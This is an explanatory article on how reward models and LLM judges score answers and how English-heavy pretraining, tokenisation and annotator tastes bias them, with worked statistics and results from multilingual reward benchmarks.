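# Language and Style Bias in Reward Models and LLM Judges

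## How reward models and judge models reach a score

Reward models and judge models are language models that score the writing of other language models. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number. A judge model takes an instruction and one or two answers, then generates text that gives a grade or picks the better answer. Developers train new models on these scores and researchers use them to rank finished models, mostly because having people read every answer would be slow and expensive. Either kind of model can be called an "evaluator".

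Scores from reward models and judge models can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the quality of an answer. Language models learn mostly from English text, and the people who mark answers as better or worse have preferences about length, layout and tone. Both can affect the score, in ways that depend on how it is produced. The process usually starts with a person comparing two answers.

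### Preference pairs

Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally train the language model further so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The language model being trained in the last step is called the policy.

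Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response the annotator chose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The data was over 96% English. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so in more than a quarter of cases the label depended on who gave it.

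Many projects also ask how much better the preferred response is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Lambert notes that most teams then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". A slight preference for a tidier layout and a firm rejection of a factual error therefore produce the same kind of label. Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank. "Chosen" also means only that a response was judged better than the other one shown, so both may be wrong.

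Language models increasingly supply the labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. This seems roughly right for random disagreement, but it understates human bias when annotators share a taste, since hiring more people with that taste does not average it out.

### From a base model to a number

To build a standard reward model, engineers start from an existing language model, the base model, which has usually been trained to follow instructions. Its final layer turns an internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The engineers replace that layer with a small one that computes a single number from the representation at the last token of the response. The rest of the network starts with the base model's weights, and training on preference pairs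 then adjusts them. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which tests reward models in 23 languages, calls this design a classifier reward model and distinguishes it from generative and implicit ones.

The annotators never gave a number, only a choice. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that an annotator picks A over B is then

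P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so training adjusts the model's weights most for the pairs it orders wrongly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

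A reward model's average scores on prompts in different languages cannot show on their own whether it is biased, because the training loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. If a reward model averages 3 on English prompts and 1 on Swahili prompts, the gap could be bias or an offset that the training data did not determine.

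The Bradley-Terry model also assumes, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that preferences are transitive, that one number captures them, that only the difference in that number matters, and that it makes no difference which annotator gave the label. These assumptions often fail in practice. Suppose two answers have the same content, but one is a bulleted list and the other a paragraph, and 65 of 100 annotators prefer the list. A reward model that fits these labels exactly scores the list log(65/35), or about 0.62, higher than the paragraph. The preferences of the other 35 annotators only make that gap somewhat smaller.

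### Verdicts in words

A generative reward model gives its verdict as text or as the probability of a particular word, so it needs no new scoring layer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers both variants. One simple version scores a response by the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. *RRC* (2026) reports that many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they score. Lambert treats generative reward modelling and "LLM-as-a-judge" as one technique, and the two do overlap, since a judge model serves as a reward model when its verdicts are used in training.

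A judge's instructions can be short. In a widely copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, the model is told to act as an impartial judge of two responses and to consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must write a brief comparison and then choose A, B or a tie, without favouring a response for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. Rewarding detail conflicts somewhat with ignoring length, and the prompt doesn't mention language, dialect or formatting. An instruction to be impartial is only part of the input text, so experiments are needed to show whether it works.

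Some developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. Lambert's example, for a question about museum artefacts, has ten criteria. Most concern content, but one is engaging language and another is consistent style and format, so style is explicitly part of the score.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) distinguish scoring one response from choosing between two. A classifier reward model scores each response alone, so presentation order cannot affect the scores, and the resulting rankings are always transitive. A judge that compares two responses side by side may change its choice when their order is swapped, and it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

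### What training does with the score

A policy that chased the score without restraint would drift into text unlike anything the reward model had learned from, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. The policy maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the same model before this stage of training, and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty in 2026.

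This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β and gathering terms turns the objective into a KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a remainder that π cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x), a sum over every possible response, makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum has too many terms to compute in practice, so reinforcement learning only approximates the solution. Under the formula, a response becomes likely if the model was already likely to write it and it scores well.

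β sets the balance between those two. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small β lets the score dominate. Go back to the bulleted list with its lead of 0.62, and suppose the model starts out equally likely to write the list or the paragraph. At β = 5 it ends up choosing the list about 53 times in 100. At β = 1 it chooses the list 65 times in 100, the same split as among the annotators. At β = 0.1 the odds are nearly 490 to 1. Actual training is messier than this, but the arithmetic shows how a mild majority taste can become something close to a rule. (Notation varies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write exp(β·r), so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

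The same formula gives the implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry difference. Developers can then train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and compute rewards from the trained policy. The more training has raised a response's probability, the higher its reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) groups these models with the classifiers as "discriminative" because both output only a number.

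Classifier and implicit reward models behave differently. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The implicit models performed worse than the classifiers when the researchers paraphrased the test responses or translated them into another language, but they performed about as well or better on mathematics and code.

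Razin and colleagues attribute the difficulties of implicit models to a reward that depends heavily on the exact tokens in a response. Raising the reward of one wording may do nothing for another wording with the same meaning, or may even lower its reward. They ruled out the explanation that implicit models struggle because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In a puzzle about finding a closed route through a graph that visits every point once, their implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but could not produce a single valid route. The six models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, but the findings give reason to expect that the type of evaluator matters when the language changes.

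### Two ways in for bias

Bias can enter a reward model through its base model. If the base model's training data included little Swahili, the reward model may miss errors in Swahili, and it may also inherit preferences that no annotator introduced. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained from different base models on the same preference data differed in their values. The starting model also appears in the policy formula as π₀, so the policy would keep some of its tendencies even if the score were perfectly fair.

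The other source of bias is the preference labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of preference data and found that when only one of two responses used list formatting, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists may have been clearer, so this preference is not necessarily an error. But a reward model can more easily learn from such data to favor lists in general than to recognize when a list helps. Judge models can be affected by both sources of bias too, because most of the general models behind them have also had preference training.

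### Accuracy gap, flip rate, directional preference

Complaints that an evaluator is "biased against" a language can mean three separate things.

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator ranks the better response higher. Razin and colleagues give half credit for a tie. The **accuracy gap** is accuracy in English minus accuracy in the other language or dialect.

The **flip rate** is the share of comparisons whose verdict changes when only the language or style of presentation changes. Gureja and colleagues use a similar measure, the agreement between a model's verdicts in English and in another language, corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

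A model has a **directional preference** if it consistently favours one language, dialect or style when the content is equal. For style, Bharadwaj and colleagues count how often a model picks the version with an exaggerated stylistic feature, and compare this with how often people pick it.

An invented example shows how these come apart. A judge compares 100 pairs of answers in English, and then the same 100 pairs in Swahili. It must pick a winner each time. It is right on 90 pairs in English and on 80 in Swahili, as follows:

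| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in English** | 78 | 12 |
| **Wrong in English** | 2 | 8 |

The accuracy gap is 10 percentage points (12 minus 2), and the flip rate is 14% (12 plus 2). If the off-diagonal cells had been 7 and 7, the gap would have been zero but the flip rate would still have been 14%. Some of the flips may be random, because a judge that samples its words can give a different verdict for the same English pair the second time. A common remedy, which Lambert mentions, is to set the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in word choice) to zero.

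Testing whether the judge prefers English requires pairs that mix the languages, because both answers in every earlier pair were in the same language. On 100 further pairs of equivalent answers, one in English and one in Swahili, with ties allowed, the judge calls 90 ties and picks each language 5 times. This judge is less accurate in Swahili and unstable between the two languages, but it has no directional preference. (A real study would need more than ten decided pairs to rule out a small one.) Another judge could be equally accurate in both languages when the two answers share one, yet pick the English answer every time the languages are mixed.

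## What a reward model inherits from pretraining

A reward model gets nearly all its knowledge of language from pretraining, before it is trained on preference pairs. Its base model learned to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. English makes up more of that text than any other language, though the margin depends on what one counts.

### English on the web and in training data

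Many training sets begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in its July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (W3Techs, 2026) counts whole sites instead of pages, and puts English at 49.5% in mid-August. In a sample of pages from August 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that 35.9% were only in English, 25.0% combined English with another language, and 37.3% had no English. So about three in five pages in that sample contained some English.

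*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages but only 18.5% of speakers worldwide. Chinese is under-represented, with 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of speakers, as is Arabic, with 0.7% and 4.1%. German, with 5.7% of pages and 1.6% of speakers, is even more over-represented relative to its number of speakers than English.

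The web's language mix is only a rough guide to the mix in a model's training data, because developers filter the crawl, repeat the parts they like, and add books and code. They seldom publish a full breakdown by language. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared up to 12 language models. They found the training mixtures "not fully available", so they ranked the models by how well each handled many languages. Of three models they examined closely, Llama 2 was the least multilingual, and Apertus, whose developers used a more balanced mix, was the most.

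*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining data as confidential and tries to infer it from the probability each model assigns to a million documents from known collections. These collections were sources such as Wikipedia, books and GitHub code, so the estimates don't separate languages.

The spread of AI-generated text on the web, especially in English, makes it harder to separate bias from pretraining and bias from preference training. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 32.8% of English-only pages contain AI-written or AI-edited text, against 17.0% of pages without English. Since most chatbots have had preference training, a new base model may pick up some of the tastes of earlier annotators from web text, and more of them in English.

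### Tokenisation

A separate program, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens before a language model receives it. Its vocabulary usually comes from merging sequences of characters that often occur together in a sample of text. Common English words become single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in the sample take several.

The usual measure is the tokenisation premium: the number of tokens a text needs in one language, divided by the number its English version needs. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured it on 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English across seven current tokenisers. The median of 124 translations needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many, depending on the tokeniser. These are the premiums for three families that often serve as base models:

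| | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Arabic | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| Wolof | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Hindi | 2.63 | 4.56 | 1.34 |
| Khmer | 8.50 | 6.27 | 2.43 |

Serval's company lab presents its own French tokeniser in the same paper, but these three tokenisers are open, so anyone can repeat the counts. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) also reports large differences between tokenisers. Bengali takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokeniser and about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

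Script explains part of the pattern. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers 200 languages, and among those with few speakers, the ones in Latin script have low premiums while the others have very high ones. Tamasheq, a Berber language, needs far fewer tokens in Latin letters than in its own Tifinagh script. But Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, had the highest GPT-4o premium in the audit that included Bengali.

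The sample used to build the vocabulary matters too. Serval trained small tokenisers on English and French parliamentary text, varying only the proportions of the two languages. With no French in the sample, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With a quarter French, it needed 1.17 times as many, and adding more French barely helped. Commercial tokenisers have to cover many languages and code with one vocabulary, so their developers face a harder trade-off.

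A high premium reduces how much text fits in a reward model's input. Christian and colleagues capped the input at 1,024 tokens when they trained reward models for the experiments described below. At Llama 3's premiums, that cap fits a Hindi text whose English version would take about 390 tokens, or a Khmer text whose English version would take 120. Text beyond the cap cannot affect the score.

Finer splitting also gives the network more work. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* that the first layers of their models used much of their capacity to reassemble Arabic words from fragments, even though they had built the tokeniser from equal amounts of five languages. Serval also cites a study of 16 African languages in which accuracy was lower where words broke into more tokens. This is a correlation, and such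 languages often have less training data too. If these effects carry over to reward models, I would expect them to appear first as an accuracy gap. I see no obvious reason for them to make a model prefer an English answer to an equally good one in Khmer.

### Whether models work in English

Each layer of the network passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next. Researchers can apply the final, word-predicting layer to a hidden state from the middle of the network to see which words are most probable at that point. When Llama 2 translates between two non-English languages, this method often finds the English word in the middle layers. Such results led to the idea that language models translate their input into English, process it in English, and translate the result back.

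Bayazit and colleagues found the English signal weaker in Aya-23, a multilingual model, and weaker still in Apertus. They then used a second method, which ignores words and matches each hidden state to the language whose typical hidden states it most resembles. In Llama 3.1, reading off words still gave a strong English signal at layers where the second method already matched the hidden states to the language of the task. "Thinking in English" is therefore partly a product of the method used to measure it, although the ordering of the models suggests that training data matters as well.

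Models can also develop a shared space for several languages without a dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share from 90% down to 20%, and trained another without English. In every 12-layer model, the early and late layers were mostly specific to one language, while the middle layers responded to all of them. The researchers traced failures outside English to tokenisation and to weaker features in the middle and late layers.

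A shared space lets a reward model apply what it learned from English preference pairs to an answer in French. How well this works is limited by how closely the model's representations of the two languages match, and a poor match could produce errors or flipped verdicts. Neither study scored any answers, so neither can show a preference for English.

### From base model to reward model

The new scoring layer has one weight for each number in the last hidden state, typically a few thousand weights in a model with billions. The base model therefore already represents almost everything the reward model can detect in a text, at least when training begins.

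Preference training then adjusts the weights using comparatively little data. One of the sets that Christian and colleagues used has about 77,000 pairs, or at most 158 million tokens at 1,024 tokens per response. Mortazavi and colleagues describe a Persian web corpus of 72.9 billion tokens, more than 460 times as many, and Persian makes up only 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages. If the preference pairs are mostly in English, they contain few direct corrections for errors in other languages.

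The choice of base model measurably affects a reward model's quality. Ahrabian and colleagues turned 40 chat models into reward models with the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons in English. About half of the top 30 entries on its leaderboard in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models, yet the best other base models of similar size scored 3% to 14% higher. Instruction tuning the base model first also affects the score. A reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, and one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 83.2.

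A reward model's rankings also depend partly on its base model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. The preference data also affected the rankings, but this bias remained after the researchers separated the models by training data.

### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that such preferences come from pretraining. They built on exhaustive token search, a method that scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question and ranks the results. In earlier work, some of the same researchers applied this method to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", using two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model based on Google's Gemma gave its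 top scores to variants of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

They then tested this on ten public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six based on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and scored words from two psychological dictionaries instead of the whole vocabulary. One dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family").

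For the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the models were responding to meaning. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

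The results for the second dictionary, which covers moral values, are harder to interpret. Llama models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. A model that valued loyalty should not also rank it higher as the worst thing in the world. Some of the differences may therefore reflect a bias toward certain words regardless of the question.

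The researchers next compared the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to 82 nouns that were single tokens in both. The split between agency and communion appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had not yet had any preference training.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, using the formula given earlier with one model as the starting point and the other as the trained policy. In practice, the log ratio of the two models' probabilities heavily overweights tokens that neither model would produce, so they multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 then scores about 0.32. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio over seven times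 as large, but its weighted score is nearly zero.

They checked the measure by training a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and it recovered all ten. When they used it to measure the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last. The double asterisk that opens bold type in Markdown ranked last, because Gemma was much more likely to begin its answer in bold. This style feature separated the two models even more than "Love" did. Across all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

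### How much preference training removes

Public reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. With the 77,000 pairs mentioned above, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed only during roughly the first third of training.

They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The choice of dataset had little effect, but the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more pairs and mostly disappeared at about 100,000.

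A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and its gap with the Llama-based one remained at the largest amount of data. There was also a clear gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, those models differ in more than the number of pairs, because that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its preferences too.

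The 100,000 figure may not apply generally, because it comes from models of two and three billion parameters and a single question about the greatest thing ever. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Updating all the weights might erase more of the inherited preferences, or erase them sooner. But the test concerned common English words. A preference involving a language that hardly appears in the preference data could well last longer, since little in the training would counteract it.

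### The missing experiment

These results are strong evidence that the base model affects a reward model's preferences, but much weaker evidence that the language mix does. Llama and Gemma differ in their tokenisers, architecture, data filtering and instruction tuning as well as in the languages they learned from. Instruction tuning alone can change preferences a great deal, and for some English dialects it reverses them. The pretrained models already split between agency and communion, so instruction tuning did not create that difference, but any of the other factors could have.

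The answers were also mostly single English words. Christian and colleagues point to earlier searches over longer answers, up to nine tokens, that gave similar results. Even so, a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" does not show how a reward model would score a paragraph in Swahili, or whether it would prefer a paragraph in English.

A direct test would be to pretrain several copies of one model with different shares of English, train each into a reward model on the same preference pairs, and compare their accuracy gaps, flip rates and directional preferences. We know of no such experiment. Harrasse and colleagues have released models pretrained on different language mixes that could be used for it, but these have fewer than 200 million parameters and may be too weak to judge responses well.

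In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) provide the closest evidence on values. They trained 40 small models with the same architecture, tokeniser and recipe, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They aligned pairs of models using 3,000 common English words, then checked where 1,000 other English concepts fell on scales such as red to white or individual to collective. Adding a language moved the concepts more than changing the random seed did, even when both models had seen the same amount of English. Different languages could move a concept in opposite directions.

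So the language mix can change associations between English concepts, and is a plausible cause of differences like the one between Llama and Gemma. However, the shifts were largest in the middle layers and smaller near the end of the network, where a reward model's scoring layer sits. It is unknown whether they would affect the reward model's scores.

A high share of English in the training data may affect accuracy less than a shortage of data in other languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied English from 0% to 100% of the training data for models covering 30 languages. With the total amount of data fixed, the models predicted text in the other languages about as well until English reached roughly 40%. The study tested only prediction, which is a different skill from judging text.

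*Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) tests reward models that score each step of a solution, but it varies the English share of the fine-tuning data and doesn't change pretraining. As little as 1% English improved results across 11 languages, and most of the gains came before English reached half of the data. A mix with 70% English did better than English alone.

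## Accuracy and consistency outside English

An evaluator whose base model was trained on little text in a language should judge answers in that language less accurately. Most researchers test this with pairs of answers in the same language, which is a different task from choosing between an English answer and a Swahili one. The results have two weaknesses. Evaluators go out of date within a year or two. Many test items were also translated from English, so an evaluator's apparent mistakes may be due to translation errors.

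### RewardBench in 23 languages

The first large test, M-RewardBench, is a translation of the English benchmark RewardBench. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. In 2024 Gureja and colleagues ran the items through Google Translate and removed those that make sense only in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". That left 2,869 items in each of 23 languages, divided into Chat, Chat-Hard (trickier comparisons), Safety and Reasoning.

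In one set of published scores, all 23 evaluators did worse outside English than in English. Generative reward models lost about 3 points on average and 6 at worst. Classifier and implicit reward models lost over 8 points on average and over 13 at worst.

For the ten evaluators with the highest multilingual scores, the losses by category were as follows, in percentage points:

| | Published average | Seven generative models | Three others |
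|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 6.2 | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 6.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

(The two right-hand columns average the published losses for each model, and the results differ slightly from the published overall averages.) Most of the difference between the types comes from Chat, where two of the three non-generative models, one of them a classifier, lost over 20 points. This result is less clear-cut than that of Razin and colleagues, whose classifiers handled translation better than their implicit models did.

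Averages also hide differences between languages. The classifier Tülu 2.5 13B scored 75.2% in Portuguese but 56.3% in Hindi (guessing would give 50%). GPT-4 Turbo, the best evaluator at the time, scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

These scores are now mostly out of date. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested three newer evaluators on the benchmark. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model used as a judge, averaged 90.8% over the 23 languages, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model, averaged 88.2%, about 12 points higher than the best classifier of its size in 2024. The third, Magistral-Small-2509, averaged 78.9%, lower than GPT-4 Turbo.

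The Skywork result is more surprising because all of that model's preference data was in English. Its base model, Qwen3, is multilingual, and that seems to have been enough for Skywork to rank answers well in other languages. Its accuracy is still somewhat uneven, averaging 90.7% in the six Western European languages that Zhang and colleagues list separately, which implies about 87.3% in the other 17. For Qwen3.6, the two figures are 91.3% and 90.6%. The paper's table has no English column, so it does not give the accuracy gap between English and other languages.

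High scores on M-RewardBench are also weak evidence of accuracy in low-resource languages such as Yoruba or Khmer, because the benchmark covers only languages that Gureja and colleagues classify as high-resource or mid-resource.

### How often verdicts change

Accuracy alone does not show how often verdicts change with the language. Researchers usually measure that with a kappa statistic:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

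A κ of 1 means identical verdicts, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The hypothetical judge from earlier, with accuracies of 90% in English and 80% in Swahili, gave matching verdicts on 86% of the pairs. Two independent sets of verdicts with the same accuracies would agree 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The judge's κ is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46.

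None of the evaluators that Gureja and colleagues tested was fully consistent across languages, and the more accurate ones were not always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B (76.6% to 71.8%), but Llama's verdicts in other languages matched its English verdicts more closely. Most of the mismatches were in the Chat category. The generative models had fewer in Reasoning and Safety, where there is more often a clear right answer.

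The best-known figure on consistency comes from Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They gave five judge models the same material in up to 25 languages, covering question answering, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. They used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater. Their headline result is an average of about 0.3, meaning that agreement got roughly three tenths of the way from chance to perfect. The values in their main table are lower still. They average 0.24 when the judge answered "correct" or "incorrect" and 0.17 when it gave a grade from 1 to 5. (Fleiss' kappa treats grades of 4 and 5 as no closer than 1 and 5, which makes grades look worse.)

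Fu and Liu had the judges assess only correct reference answers, because parallel wrong answers are hard to obtain, so accuracy in their study is the share of answers that a judge accepted. If a judge accepts nearly everything, chance agreement is close to 100%, and a few scattered rejections are enough to push κ towards zero. A κ of 0.3 therefore does not mean that the judge changes its verdict most of the time.

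Their figures allow a rough calculation of the flip rate. If a judge accepts a share *a* of the answers, the probability that it gives different verdicts in two randomly chosen languages is 2a(1 − a)(1 − κ). Here are three of their results, with the flip rate added:

| Judge and task | Accuracy | κ | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 4% |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 42% |
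| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 21% |

The first two judges have almost the same κ, but one changes its verdict about ten times as often as the other. GPT-4o has the highest κ in the study, 0.54, yet its verdict still changes about one time in five. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) found the same problem in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* when they also scored reference answers. κ fell towards zero although raw agreement was substantial, which they call an artefact of the correction for chance. An average κ across tasks is hard to interpret without the corresponding accuracies.

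Some of the inconsistency is still real. On question answering, Spanish and German verdicts agreed with the English ones at κ between 0.30 and 0.61. On mathematics, one judge's κ between Telugu and English was 0.002. The judges accepted only 56% to 85% of the maths answers, so a skew toward one verdict explains much less of this low agreement.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained for many languages. When GPT-4o had to give a short explanation with its grade, κ rose in all four comparisons, though usually by very little. Fu and Liu also suggest taking a majority vote among three open models. The vote was usually more consistent than the worst of the three, but it beat the best in only two of ten comparisons.

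A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, since it can make the same mistake in every language. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports both measures for one judge on six datasets. Consistency (κ) was higher on MMLU-ProX, a set of difficult exam questions, than on XStoryCloze, which tests story endings (0.55 versus 0.24), but accuracy was lower (56% versus 74%).

### Poor translation or poor judging?

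Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, object to benchmarks made entirely of machine translations. Translating an English pair can remove a subtle error from the worse response or add a new one to the better response. The label may then be wrong, and even a perfect evaluator would be marked wrong. Translated text can also read oddly throughout, which may confuse an evaluator that would do well on text by native writers.

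Gureja and colleagues tested part of this objection. They translated the benchmark a second time with NLLB 3.3B, an open system they consider weaker than Google Translate, and compared ten evaluators on both versions. Scores were 1 to 3 points higher on the Google version. This effect of translation quality is not much smaller than the average loss for generative reward models. They did not try human translations, which might have raised the scores further. For the best judges of 2024, much of the apparent accuracy gap could come from translation errors.

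Bad translation is a less convincing explanation for the large losses. Every evaluator saw the same translations, and GPT-4 Turbo lost less than 2 points in Chat, so most of the Chat labels must still be correct. Wrong labels therefore cannot account for a 20-point loss on the same items. Odd wording might, if it affects a small reward model more than a large judge, but that would be a weakness in the evaluator. The newer scores support this. If Qwen3.6 matches 90.8% of the labels, then probably no more than about one in ten became wrong in translation.

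Native speakers checked samples in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. They agreed with the benchmark's labels 80% to 87% of the time at first, and 94% to 98% after a round of refinement. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers discussed the disagreements with the annotators and updated labels before measuring agreement again. Most disagreements were over safety items where an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, so they were about the purpose of the test and had little to do with translation.

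### Items made for several languages

Son and colleagues built their benchmark, MM-Eval, mostly from other material. It covers 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician. The chat items are conversations that people wrote and ranked in seven languages. Each maths item pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one, both written by a model in the language of the question. Other items depend on the language itself. Some concern rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order, and others pair a good response with a copy in which GPT-4o inserted words from other languages.

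Twelve evaluators averaged 66.7% accuracy, based on the totals in the paper's main table (its text gives 68.9%). Accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on the linguistic items and 18.4% lower on the safety items.

On the maths items, accuracy was higher in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues think this is because Qwen2.5 72B, which wrote the solutions, made cruder mistakes in those languages that were easier to spot. If so, an accuracy gap between languages depends on the test answers as well as on the evaluator, and it can shrink or even reverse when the errors in one language are more obvious.

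MM-Eval also contains translated text. Its safety items pair unsafe responses translated with Google Translate against refusals that GPT-4o-mini wrote directly in each language. The refusals were therefore more fluent as well as safer. An evaluator that chose responses by fluency alone would have done well, yet eight of the twelve evaluators scored below 50%.

Son and colleagues also tested whether MM-Eval scores predict how well reward models choose between answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each question in a set of multilingual competition maths problems, and five reward models each picked the best answer. Their success correlated strongly with their MM-Eval scores (R² = 0.85) and hardly at all with their scores on RewardBench or M-RewardBench. This gives some support to building benchmark items for each language, but the test covered only five models and one kind of task.

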